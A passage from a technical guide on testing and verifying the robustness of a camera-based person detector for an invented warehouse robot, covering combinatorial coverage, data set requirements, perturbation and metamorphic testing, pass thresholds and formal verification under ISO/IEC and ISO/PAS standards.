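- 3 × 16 = 48 from pairs of four-valued attributes
- 9 × 12 = 108 from a four-valued and a three-valued attribute
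- 3 × 9 = 27 from pairs of three-valued attributes

There are 183 pairs in total. Each test case fixes a value for all six attributes and so covers 15 pairs, which means that at least 13 cases are needed. Lighting and posture raise this minimum to 16, because they alone form 16 pairs and a case can contain only one of them. A real suite may need a few more.

The reduction from 1,728 cases to about 16 has a price. Lighting, posture and occlusion have 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 joint combinations, and 16 cases contain at most 16 of them, so at least 32 are missing. One of the missing ones can be a person lying down, partly hidden, in dim light:

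| Test case | Lighting | Posture | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dim | lying down | fully visible |
| 2 | dim | standing | partly hidden |
| 3 | bright | lying down | partly hidden |

These three cases cover a person lying down in dim light, a partly hidden person in dim light, and a partly hidden person lying down. Pair-wise coverage does not require a test that combines all three conditions, such as a person who has collapsed between two pallets in a badly lit aisle and cannot step aside.

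Three-way coverage would include this case. Lighting, posture and clothing have four values each, which gives 64 joint combinations, so the suite needs at least 64 cases to cover all 847 value triples in the table. Sixty-four cases are less than 4 percent of all possible combinations of the table's values.

A builder who worries mainly about fallen people may need fewer cases if they merge posture and occlusion into one attribute with 12 values. Pair-wise coverage then requires testing each of the 12 values in each of the four kinds of light, which takes at least 48 cases. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of testing for models that answer questions about images, makes the general point that what a covering suite guarantees depends on how testers split their factors. An assessor can therefore learn little from a claim of pair-wise coverage until the builder has shown the attributes.

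An assessor can check a claim of pair-wise coverage by counting. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, uses six attributes with 2,430 possible combinations. The developers reduce these to 25 scenarios and describe the result as pair-wise coverage. However, the six pedestrian appearances and five crossing angles alone form 30 pairs. Each scenario covers only one of these pairs, so the claim holds only if the developers excluded at least five of them as impossible.

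Testers can legitimately exclude some combinations of conditions. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a test tool for automated driving that lets testers rule out cases such as a left turn on a straight road and measure coverage over the remaining combinations. Exclusions need more care in a warehouse, because the hazard analysis covers unusual events such as a person lying down in the packing area.

Testing pairs or triples of attributes makes sense if most failures come from interactions among only a few attributes. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a method for testing deep learning systems under combined image changes, identifies this as the assumption behind combinatorial testing. Training a network does not ensure that the assumption holds. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) acknowledges that a fault may involve more attributes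 than the test suite combines. In one of its examples, the detector found a pedestrian in white trousers in a scene with a white vehicle, but missed the pedestrian when the researchers changed only the type of vehicle.

Even a combination that is in the suite may have only one image, and one success is weak evidence about a miss rate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a study of activity recognition, sets a minimum number of examples for each state and treats any state below it as a blind spot. In an illustrative calculation with a minimum of 150, walking has enough examples with 307, but forward falls and backward falls do not, with 122 each. The same minimum for all 1,728 warehouse combinations would require 259,200 images. Adding an attribute with four values would raise this to more than a million, since a more detailed description divides the same data among more combinations.

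Adding more images does not automatically help either. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when some combinations of feature values are much more frequent in the training data than others. Performance sometimes rose and sometimes fell with the skew, and adding data did not always remove the effect. This was a pilot study with classical machine learning algorithms, so its findings may not hold for deep networks, but it suggests that builders should report the detector's results for each combination as well as the number of images. *M$^3$-Test* likewise rates a test suite by the failures it exposes instead of by input coverage alone.

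### Checking that the data match

Under ISO/PAS 8800, a data set has its own life cycle, much like a piece of software. In the account by Abbaspour and colleagues, the cycle has six phases:

1. Requirements, which the builder derives from the safety requirements for the AI system and from each aspect of its ODD.
2. Design, covering the sources, the metadata and the split into training, development and test data.
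3. Implementation, meaning collection, generation and labelling.
4. Verification, a check that the data set meets its written requirements.
5. Validation, a check that it serves its intended use.
6. Maintenance, which keeps the data set current while the product is in operation.

The builder carries out safety analyses during requirements, design and implementation, and turns any gap they reveal into a new requirement. The builder also derives requirements from properties listed in ISO/PAS 8800, such as accuracy, completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability. Completeness means the data cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. A dataset with no night images would be incomplete for a vehicle that drives at night.

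Verification is only as good as the requirement it checks. Abbaspour and colleagues give a minimum of 2,200 frames of real-world test data as an example of a proper requirement. This is easy to check, but 2,200 frames of people standing in bright light would meet it. A requirement for the invented robot should also specify the attributes, the coverage strength and the minimum number of images for each combination, so that a data set without kneeling people fails.

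Independence means that no information leaks from the training data into the test data. Cameras record many nearly identical frames per second, so a random split puts some of them in each set, and a detector that has only memorised its training images scores well. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of road-mapping methods whose performance on two public driving data sets fell significantly once the researchers separated training and test data by location. The warehouse builder should split by recording day and by person, and also by site if other warehouses will buy the robot.

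Completeness and representativeness conflict. If the four postures are equally represented, a quarter of the test images show somebody lying down, far more than on a normal working day, whereas a set that copies a normal working day may contain no such image. One solution is to keep two test sets, one for finding weak combinations and another, sampled according to the usage profile, for estimating the miss rate.

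All of these checks rely on correct attribute labels, and labelling thousands of images by posture, light and occlusion is slow. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses large pretrained models to assign the attributes, then searches for the combinations on which a network performs badly. Because the labels are sometimes wrong, the method corrects for noise. A builder who uses automatic labels to claim coverage should check the rare cases by hand, since one image of a kneeling worker mislabelled "lying down" can make an otherwise empty combination look covered.

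### Attributes that nobody listed

The main weakness of this approach is that it measures coverage only over the attributes somebody listed. The warehouse table omits a wet floor that reflects the lamps, plastic film hanging from a pallet, and a worker carrying a large box in front of his chest. A builder could test all 1,728 combinations without including any of these. Three-way coverage does not help, because it combines the same six attributes more thoroughly.

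A network may also react to features that nobody would think to list. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) warns that weaknesses a network has learned can lead to more critical behaviour than the external influences testers usually suspect. Networks can also react strongly to slight variations, such as in the weather, so it is hard to generalise from a few sampled scenarios to a whole domain. Deliberate attacks are harder still to cover. Adding "printed pattern" as a fifth kind of clothing would bring ordinary patterned shirts into the test, but it would not show how the detector responds to a pattern computed to defeat it.

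The easiest remedy is to ask people who know the site. A cleaner knows when the floor is wet, and a shift supervisor knows which lamps fail and where people take shortcuts. But they notice what makes the work difficult for people, so they may not think of conditions that make images hard for a network to interpret.

Field data can capture scenes that nobody anticipated. Before anyone relies on the protective stop, an operator can steer the robot around the warehouse while it records images, and the builder can look for scenes that fit none of the listed values. TR 5469 recommends physical tests partly because they can reveal hazards that the analysis missed. But at 10 encounters an hour, one robot needs about 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, to meet a scene that occurs once in a million encounters. A fleet of 50 robots needs about 12 weeks of continuous running, so recording during operation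 is likely to turn up more rare scenes than trials before delivery.

Simulation produces rare scenes on demand. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), a text-to-image model generates pictures from prompts that combine attribute values, and combinatorial testing keeps the number of combinations manageable. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of Kassel, propose synthetic data to fill gaps in data sets for automated driving. Someone building a person detector for a warehouse could generate hundreds of images of people lying between pallets this way. Under TR 5469, the builder would have to argue that the images are realistic enough, for example by measuring how they differ from real ones or by testing whether human observers can tell them apart. But a simulator varies only what it is programmed to vary, so it is better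 at filling gaps in the table than at finding attributes the table lacks.

An assessor can still judge the list by how it has grown. Gladisch and colleagues expect to extend a test set gradually as experience with the perception function increases. If the builder has to add another attribute after each week of recordings from the warehouse, the list is not ready. If the builder has nothing to add for several weeks, the assessor has some reason to accept the list, but only for scenes common enough to occur within those weeks.

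## Stating a robustness property and testing it with perturbed images

A test set that covers the right scenes still doesn't specify what the detector must do when one of them looks slightly different. A perturbation is a change to an input, such as one caused by a dusty lens, sensor noise or an attacker. A robustness property specifies which perturbations the detector has to withstand and which part of its output has to stay intact. The builder has to write this property down before testing, because a claim such as "robust to poor light" can't be tested until someone specifies how poor the light may be and what counts as a failure.

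### When a person counts as detected

In its introduction, ISO/IEC 24029-2 illustrates robustness with a classifier, a network that gives a whole image one label. The question in the example is whether changing one pixel of an image labelled "car" would change its label.

This question is too narrow for a person detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a lamp fails, the box around a worker may vanish, shrink to his upper body or drop to a very low score, all without any label changing.

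Let x be an image and g the box that an annotator drew around the worker. The usual measure of how well a reported box b fits is intersection over union:

IoU(b, g) = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them.

The worker counts as detected, written D(x) = 1, if the detector reports at least one box that

- has the label "person",
- has a confidence score of at least τ, and
- has an IoU with g of at least θ.

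Otherwise D(x) = 0, which means the detector missed the person. The tester has to use the same τ the robot uses in operation, because a lower value gives fewer misses but more needless stops, which makes the results look better than they are.

Computer vision researchers often set θ at 0.5, which can be too lenient for a protective stop. Suppose the invented robot uses the bottom edge of the box to estimate a worker's distance, assuming that his feet are on a flat floor. Its camera looks straight ahead from a height of 1 metre and has a focal length of 800 pixels, so a point on the floor d metres away appears 800/d pixels below the horizon. A worker 1.7 metres tall who stands 2 metres away fills a box 680 pixels high, and his feet are 400 pixels below the horizon.

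In poor light the detector misses the person's shins, and the box ends 100 pixels too high. The robot now estimates the person's distance as 800/300, or about 2.7 metres. If the stopping zone is 2.5 metres deep, the robot drives on, although the IoU is 580/680, or 0.85. The builder should therefore derive the overlap requirement from the stopping zone, for example as a limit on how far the bottom edge of the box may move.

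### The four properties

ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines four robustness properties and allows others. In the formulas below, S(x) is the set of all versions of image x that a perturbation can produce, such as the same scene at every light level from 20 to 50 lux. The person-detection interpretations of the properties are adaptations for the invented robot.

Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its input changes. For a worker whom the detector finds in the original image, it requires

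D(x′) = 1 for every x′ in S(x).

ISO/IEC calls a robustness question with a yes-or-no answer the closed-end form. In the open-ended form, the tester looks for the largest perturbation at which the person is still detected, and the size of that perturbation is the safe radius. A tester who uses a stability criterion has to specify the input domain, the range of outputs and the expected property.

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies. Let s(x) be the highest confidence score among the boxes that fit the worker well enough. The property sets a limit δ:

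|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in S(x).

If a worker's score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when a lamp fails, the detection is stable at τ = 0.5, but a little dust on the lens may then cause the detector to miss the worker. ISO/IEC considers sensitivity especially suitable for networks that estimate a quantity, so a builder could also limit the change in the estimated distance. A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative. This contradicts the definition above it, which readers should follow instead.

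Relevance is the order in which parts of the input influence the output. If R(A) is the influence of image region A on the detection, the builder might require

R(worker) > R(A) for every other region A.

A detector that relies on the yellow stripe painted along an aisle would violate this. One of ISO/IEC's examples checks whether the pixels most relevant to identifying a vehicle lie on a particular part of it, such as the wheels. Experts can disagree about which orderings are acceptable, so ISO/IEC recommends agreeing in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote. In the December 2025 draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC adds that a relevance analysis is valid for one image at a time and is hard to generalise.

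Reachability concerns the robot in motion. Let z(t) be the positions and speeds of robot and worker at time t, and let C be the set of states in which they touch. The property is

z(t) is not in C, for every t and every permitted starting state.

Checking the criterion requires a model of how the robot moves and how its surroundings respond. If the surroundings behave randomly, the criterion becomes a limit on the probability of reaching C.

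Suppose the invented robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react to a detection and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1.575 metres to stop, 0.45 metres before braking and 1.125 metres while braking. If a worker stands at the edge of the 2.5-metre zone, the robot can travel 0.925 metres, which takes about 0.6 seconds, before it must detect him to stop in time. At ten frames per second, the detector can miss him in six consecutive frames and the robot still stops 2.5 centimetres short of him, but it hits him if the detector misses a seventh.

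Stability and sensitivity are the easiest of the four properties to test with perturbed images. Testers mostly check them locally, around one image at a time. ISO/IEC gives the example that a car should still be classified as a car when the image is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A local result applies only to the image tested. A global property covers every possible input, but it is hard to define for camera images because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

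### Three families of method

In TR 24029-1, the overview from 2021, ISO/IEC sorts the methods for assessing robustness into three families:

- Statistical methods run the network on a specified data set and calculate a figure, such as the share of workers missed in dim light. Another tester with the same network and data can reproduce it.
- Formal methods, the subject of Part 2, prove a property instead of testing it, for example for all brightness changes up to a limit.
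- Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. In a field trial, for example, a colleague walks in front of the robot in a real aisle while a safety engineer watches. Others may not be able to reproduce the result exactly, because it includes a subjective assessment.

Each family of methods gives only a partial indication of robustness, so ISO/IEC expects evaluators to combine them. Testers can darken stored images of a worker, prove that a property holds for all such darkenings, or switch off the lamps and walk in front of the robot. Only the live test also shows whether the brakes respond in time.

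TR 24029-1 also describes a typical workflow in which the evaluator states the goals and metrics, plans and conducts the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the objective. If it has not, the evaluator returns to an earlier step and may change the metrics. This is reasonable while a team is still learning how to test its detector, but it also lets a builder keep looking for a metric that the detector passes. An assessor should therefore ask for dated versions of the test protocol, including those for tests the detector failed.

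### From a safety requirement to a threshold

ISO/PAS 8800 requires carmakers to trace the requirements on an AI system back to the safety requirements of the vehicle. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through this for a network that finds stop signs:

1. Vehicle safety analysis determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
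2. The number of signs expected on those miles then gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them.
3. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so engineers use the frame rate and worst-case braking to set a requirement per frame. The network must detect the sign correctly in 95 percent of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and demand that the reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.
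4. Engineers translate these into one machine learning metric, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score summarises how many objects a detector finds, how many of its reports are false and how well its boxes fit.
5. The network must reach the same score under four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, three of ambient light, and three each of obscuration and damage to the sign.

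Hawkins puts no figures on steps 1 and 2, so a reader cannot check that 95 percent follows from them. He notes that the builder has to justify the choice of 0.90. That would be difficult, because a detector that finds 90 percent of the signs with no false alarms also has an average precision of 0.90. It passes step 4 while missing 10 percent of the signs, twice as many as step 3 allows. A network can also meet the requirement in step 3 while missing the same one sign in 20 in every frame, and the car would then drive past that sign.

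The warehouse builder can avoid both problems by scoring encounters. Given the braking figures above, an encounter fails if the detector misses the worker in seven consecutive frames, starting when he is 2.5 metres away. The share of failed encounters corresponds to the miss rate P(M).

### A perturbation test for the warehouse robot

The test starts from the circumstances listed in the hazard analysis. For each one, the tester names the change it causes in the image and finds something to measure on site:

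| Circumstance | Change in the image | Measurement on site |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp fails above an aisle | Darker and noisier | Illuminance at floor level |
| Dust settles on the lens | Less contrast, soft blotches | Contrast of a printed chart just before the weekly cleaning |
| Low sun shines through the loading door | Washed-out or fully white areas | Contrast of the chart at different times of day and year |
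| Robot turns during a long exposure | Motion blur | Exposure time and turning speed |

These measurements set the severity ranges. If the camera exposes for 20 milliseconds in dim light while the robot turns at 30 degrees per second, the view rotates by 0.6 degrees. At a focal length of 800 pixels, this smears the image over about 8 pixels, so the test has to include blur up to at least that length. Ready-made corruption software usually offers a few numbered severity levels, and a calculation like this is needed to tell which level matches conditions in the warehouse.

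The tester then applies each perturbation to recorded encounters, at several points in its range including both ends. The annotated boxes remain valid, because darkening an image does not change the worker's position in it. The draft of Part 3 requires testers to consider each perturbation separately whenever possible and also to evaluate meaningful combinations. It also warns that robustness can change when developers adapt a network to particular hardware, for example by using less precise arithmetic. The tester should therefore test the version of the network that will run on the robot.

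At the most severe perturbation levels, some workers may be invisible even to a human looking at the image. The tester should keep these images and report them separately, because the worker is still in the aisle and something other than the detector has to stop the robot in those conditions.

After this the tester counts the failed encounters for each condition. The following results are invented, with a threshold of 1 percent per condition fixed beforehand:

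| Condition | Encounters | Failed | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | Pass |
| Dim light | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | Pass |
| Dusty lens | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | Pass |
| Glare | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | Pass |
| Dim light and dusty lens | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% | Fail |

The detector passes every condition except the combination. Dim light adds 4 failures to the 2 on clean images and dust adds 7, so adding the effects would give 13 failures in the last row instead of 78. The average over all five rows is 2 percent, which doesn't show where the problem is. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 says that a metric discards information and can obscure safety problems, which is a general reason to report several figures.

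The draft of Part 3 describes scoring such a test either by the drop in performance between normal and perturbed conditions or by the share of test cases that fail. A limit on the drop can favour the worse detector. With a limit of 1.5 percentage points, a detector that misses 10 percent of workers in clean images and 11 percent in dusty ones passes, while one that misses 0.1 percent in clean images and 2 percent in dusty ones fails. For a protective stop, the threshold should therefore apply to the failure rate, and the drop is useful for diagnosis.

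When the detector fails, the developers will probably add dim and dusty images to the training data and run the test again. If they keep using the same test encounters, they gradually tune the detector to those encounters. The builder needs new encounters for the final test, preferably from people who did not develop the detector. TR 5469 mentions independent test teams as one way to detect when a network fits its training data too closely.

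### Metamorphic testing

Testing with stored labels requires somebody to mark every worker in every image. In metamorphic testing, the tester instead changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. If T is the change to the image and T* the expected change to the boxes, the requirement is

f(T(x)) ≈ T*(f(x)),

where f(x) is the list of boxes the detector reports for image x. Possible relations for the warehouse robot are:

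- If the tester mirrors the image, the boxes should mirror too.
- If the tester shifts the image 20 pixels to the left, every box should move 20 pixels to the left.
- If the tester darkens the image slightly, every worker should still have a box.
- If the tester covers a worker completely with a picture of a pallet, his box should disappear.

The last relation guards against a detector that reports a person wherever one usually stands. It would pass the darkening test easily.

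The method compares two outputs, so it works on unlabelled images, as ISO/IEC notes in the draft of Part 3. A robot that records ten frames per second collects 360,000 images in ten hours, far more than anyone would label. Software can check the relations on all of them and flag violations for the builder to inspect.

The method detects only inconsistent outputs, so it overlooks errors that the detector makes consistently. If the detector misses a kneeling worker in both the original and the mirrored image, the outputs agree and the test passes. Choosing the relation also takes judgement. Rotating the image by 90 degrees would make a standing worker seem to float on his side, a scene the robot will never encounter, so a miss there means little.

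### Graded techniques in TR 5469

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 names metamorphic testing among several ways to search for data that affect stability, under its criterion (d), on stable results. Annex C.5 grades techniques for robustness on the same cumulative scale of low, middle and high requirements as the measures for data. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists these techniques:

| Requirement | Techniques | What they involve |
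|---|---|---|
| Low | Regularisation | Penalising needlessly complicated solutions during training |
| | Cross-validation | Training several times and checking each model on data held back from it |
| | Randomised training | Adding randomness to the training process |
| | Model size exploration | Training networks of different sizes and comparing them |
| Middle | Adversarial training | Training on images computed to cause errors |
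| | Smoothing | Typically, combining the outputs for many noisy copies of an image |
| | Adversarial example generation or detection tests | Searching for inputs that cause errors, or testing whether the system notices them |
| High | Evaluation of the maximum safe radius | Measuring how large a change the output withstands |
| | Formally checked robust training and smoothing | Backing the middle-level measures with a proof |

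Most of the entries at the low level are methods for building a better network. An assessor cannot tell from the use of regularisation whether the robot will detect a worker in a dim aisle. Cross-validation measures how well a network handles images left out of training, but those images normally come from the same recordings as the training images. The adversarial tests at the middle level and the safe radius at the high level provide stronger evidence.

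None of the listed techniques requires testing with dust, glare or darkness, so a builder could carry out the entire high level without running the perturbation test above. The builder has to add that test on the basis of criterion (d).

Clause 9.3.3 recommends smaller models if they meet the other objectives, because large ones can be too sensitive. But a smaller network may miss distant or partly hidden workers, so the builder should compare network sizes on the perturbed encounters as well as on clean images.

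### Who sets the pass mark

The documents that describe these tests contain no numerical pass mark for robustness. The 5 degrees of rotation in ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an example, and under that standard whoever writes a sensitivity criterion chooses its thresholds. In TR 24029-1, the evaluator chooses the decision criteria as part of the first step. TR 5469 mentions 95 percent, but only as an example of a statistical confidence level.

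The draft of Part 3 is the strictest about procedure. It requires testers to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case and good practice, and to justify it in the documentation. If nobody sets a threshold at the start of the project, developers have to do so during design, taking a baseline performance measurement into account. They could then set it just below what the detector already achieves, so an assessor should ask what threshold they would have chosen if the detector had performed worse. The draft rules out an absolute threshold for some measures. For example, it says that estimates of the smallest harmful perturbation based on how well the classes separate should be used only to compare networks.

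Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers road vehicles, requires pass/fail criteria for every test case of an AI component. ISO's final draft contains a subclause on designing metrics and thresholds, but Hawkins had to derive the 0.90 threshold in his example from the vehicle's safety requirements. UL 4600 uses a safety case, in which the builder has to defend any threshold it relies on.

This is reasonable, because a miss rate that is tolerable for a slow cart behind a fence would be far too high for a fast truck in a crowded aisle, and severity scales for synthetic haze or blur have no common unit. But as a result, readers learn very little from "passed robustness testing" on a data sheet, since two builders can both claim it after tests of very different difficulty.

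For the invented robot, the threshold for a condition should follow from PL d. Let q be the share of encounters that take place in that condition, and b the part of the permitted miss rate that the builder allots to it. The highest acceptable miss rate in the condition is then

t = b / q.

The permitted miss rate for the whole robot is 10⁻⁷. Suppose dim light and a dusty lens coincide in one encounter in a thousand, and the builder allots a tenth of the permitted rate to this combination. Then t = 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 100,000 such encounters. The 1 percent limit in the invented test is a thousand times looser. Failing the test is a reason to reject the detector, but passing it is far from enough to support PL d. Even with the stricter limit, 1,000 encounters per condition would be too few to show a rate of 10⁻⁵.

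### What synthetic corruption predicts

Testers usually create perturbed images with software, because waiting for fog or dust is slow. Hawkins added synthetic images of heavy rain because the data set contained too few. His example uses mathematical models for fog, and generative AI for glare and rain. The verification data also include especially difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

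In the example, the testers aimed to show that the network performs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. They added increasing amounts of haze to the images using DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification. The selected network's mAP stayed at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. This result is for stop signs, which are flat, rigid and all look alike, so it does not carry over to workers who bend, kneel and wear different clothes.

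A level of 0.5 also needs translating before anyone can compare the network with a driver. A common way to imitate haze is to mix every pixel with white:

x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · white.

If the scale works this way, a level of 0.5 halves the contrast everywhere in the image. In real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Taking visibility as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, a sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres. A sign 10 metres away loses half only when visibility is about 43 metres. The same synthetic level can therefore stand for light or dense fog, depending on how far away the sign is.

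The conditions in the warehouse raise similar problems:

- **Darkness.** A tester may imitate a drop from 200 to 20 lux by dividing the pixel values by ten. A real camera at the same exposure also collects only a tenth of the light, and the random variation in that light becomes about three times larger relative to the signal (√10 ≈ 3.2). The software image is too clean. If the camera exposes for longer to compensate, the real image has motion blur instead.
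- **Dust.** A speck on the lens stays in the same place from frame to frame. Software that draws new random blotches for each frame gives the detector a fresh chance every time, so it underestimates how often seven misses occur in a row.
- **Glare.** Sunlight can drive part of the sensor to its maximum, which erases whatever was there. The camera may then shorten its exposure, and a worker in front of the loading door becomes a dark outline. Painting a bright spot onto a normal image reproduces neither effect outside the spot.

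The builder therefore needs evidence that the synthetic images are realistic, as with any simulated data. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, sensor models need no validation for conditions that the operating environment excludes. For example, a detector used in a warehouse that guarantees 20 lux does not need tests in complete darkness.

Paired images are a practical way to obtain this evidence, and the draft of Part 3 describes data sets of such pairs. The images in a minimal pair differ only in the condition under test. The builder could fix the camera in place, put a dummy in the aisle and photograph it through a clean lens and then a dusty one. Software would then add synthetic dust to the clean image, and the detector would process all three versions.

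Suppose the builder does this for 400 scenes, and the detector finds the dummy in every clean image. It misses the dummy in 32 of the real dusty images and 20 of the synthetic ones, so the synthetic test gives a miss rate of 5 percent where the real rate is 8 percent. The detector misses the dummy in both versions of only 12 scenes, so even after correcting the rate, the builder still could not use the synthetic test to identify most of the scenes in which real dust causes a miss.

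A failure in a synthetic test is therefore more informative than a pass. If the detector stops detecting a worker who is still plainly visible in a slightly darkened image, the builder has found a weakness without a physical trial. Synthetic tests also let the builder quickly compare candidate networks and find combinations of conditions that deserve a physical trial, such as dim light with a dusty lens. If the detector passes, the builder still needs real images from the warehouse in each condition.

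## Proving robustness with formal methods

A perturbation test checks a detector at only a few severity levels. A detector that finds a worker at 20, 35 and 50 lux may still miss him at 27. Formal verification produces a proof that covers the whole range.

### From question to result

In Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC divides the classical approach into three steps:

1. Describe the system in a formal model that captures all its possible behaviours. For a trained detector, this is the list of layers with their weights.
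2. Write the requirement as mathematics, for example D(x′) = 1 for every x′ in S(x).
3. Run a formal method, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

Most tools search for an input that breaks the requirement. The result is a proof if the tool shows that no such input exists, and a counterexample if it finds one, which anyone can check by running the network on it once. The result is inconclusive if the tool runs out of time or its calculation is too coarse, in which case the detector may or may not be robust at that point. A builder who reports only "no counterexamples found" is mixing proofs with inconclusive results, so an assessor should ask for separate counts of proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive results.

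### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a toy detector with two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, which could be the brightness of two parts of an image. It has two neurons and a score:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
score = h1 − h2 − 0.5

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The toy detector reports a person when the score is above 0. Here h1 = 1.0 and h2 = 0.2, so the score is 0.3 and it reports a person.

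Now let each input vary by up to 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.5. The quickest method is to push these ranges through the network, a technique known as interval bounds:

- x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h1.
- x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h2.
- The score is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The result is inconclusive because the bound allows a score below 0 without showing that any input produces one. No input does produce a score below 0. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h1, which needs x1 = 0.5, with the highest h2, which needs x1 = 0.7, and x1 cannot have both values.

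An exact analysis keeps track of the connection. Since x1 is never smaller than x2 in this range, h2 is simply x1 − x2, and

score = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 2·x2 − 0.5.

The score is lowest at x2 = 0.3, where it is 0.1. This proves that the toy detector reports the person for every permitted input.

If each input may vary by 0.2, the allowed inputs include (0.8, 0.2), which gives h1 = 1.0, h2 = 0.6 and a score of −0.1. The detector misses the person, so this input is a counterexample.

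For variations of up to ε, the toy detector's exact lowest score is 0.3 − 2ε as long as ε is no more than 0.2. This stays above 0 for ε below 0.15, which is the safe radius. Interval bounds give 0.3 − 4ε, which stays above 0 only for ε below 0.075. A builder who used only interval bounds could therefore justify claiming only half of the detector's actual safe radius.

### Solvers, abstract interpretation and reachability

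ISO/IEC lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as the applicable methods.

Exact analysis uses a solver. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns 0, and once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula. The solver searches the combinations of cases, often as a mixed-integer linear program in which a 0-or-1 variable records each neuron's case. The toy detector needs at most two combinations, because h1 never switches. With 100 neurons that can switch, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but the large worst case is why exact analysis gets slow. According to ISO/IEC, most current networks are piecewise linear, like this one, and the method suits them.

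Abstract interpretation avoids the search. It replaces the true set of values at each layer with a simpler shape that contains it, such as an interval. Because the shape is never too small, a requirement that holds for the shape also holds for the network. Because it may be too large, a failure proves nothing. Better shapes cost more computing time and lose less. Linear bounds, for example, keep each neuron between two sloping lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then

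ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l).

For a variation of 0.14, x1 − x2 lies between −0.08 and 0.48. Putting the upper line for h2 into the score gives a lower bound of −0.02. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.02 than the −0.26 from interval bounds, but it is still inconclusive.

The tool closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, the score is 2·x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. If x1 < x2, then h2 is 0 and the score is at least 0.46 + 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.22. The score is positive in both cases, so the requirement holds. This combination of quickly computed bounds and splitting, called branch and bound, makes abstract interpretation exact if there is enough time for all the splits.

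| Variation | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Exact lowest score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Proof by any method |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Proof, but not by interval bounds |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Proof only after splitting |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Counterexample |

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states of the whole robot and calculates, step by step, the set of states that can follow. Suppose somebody has proved that the invented robot's detector reports a worker in every frame taken from 2 metres away or less. At 1.5 metres per second and ten frames per second, the robot moves 15 centimetres between frames, so it takes the first such frame between 1.85 and 2 metres from the worker. It needs 1.575 metres to stop, so it comes to rest between 27.5 and 42.5 centimetres from the worker, and none of the reachable states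 is a collision.

The proof about the detector is the difficult part of this argument, because a reachability analysis must also specify which image the camera produces in each state. One approach is to train a second network to generate the images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that does this for an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway by camera. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof over four inputs is far easier than one over thousands of pixels, but it covers only images that the generator can produce.

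The VNN-COMP competition focuses on the network by itself, while a category of ARCH-COMP covers the behaviour of complete systems that contain a network (Sasaki, 2026).

### Where the proofs belong in the life cycle

ISO/IEC 24029-2 has a clause on robustness at each stage of a network's life. The topics in the middle column come from the standard, and the examples are for the invented robot.

| Stage | Topics in the standard | Example |
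|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Identifying the features the network recognises; checking separability | Check that detections depend on the worker and not on the aisle marking, and that workers and pallets stay well apart |
| Verification and validation | Covering parts of the input domain; measuring the impact of perturbations | Prove stability for a range of light levels and find the darkest level at which the proof still works |
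| Deployment | Robustness during deployment | Repeat the proofs on the version converted for the robot's processor |
| Operation and monitoring | Robustness on a domain of operation; changes in robustness | After each retraining, compare the new safe radii with the old ones |

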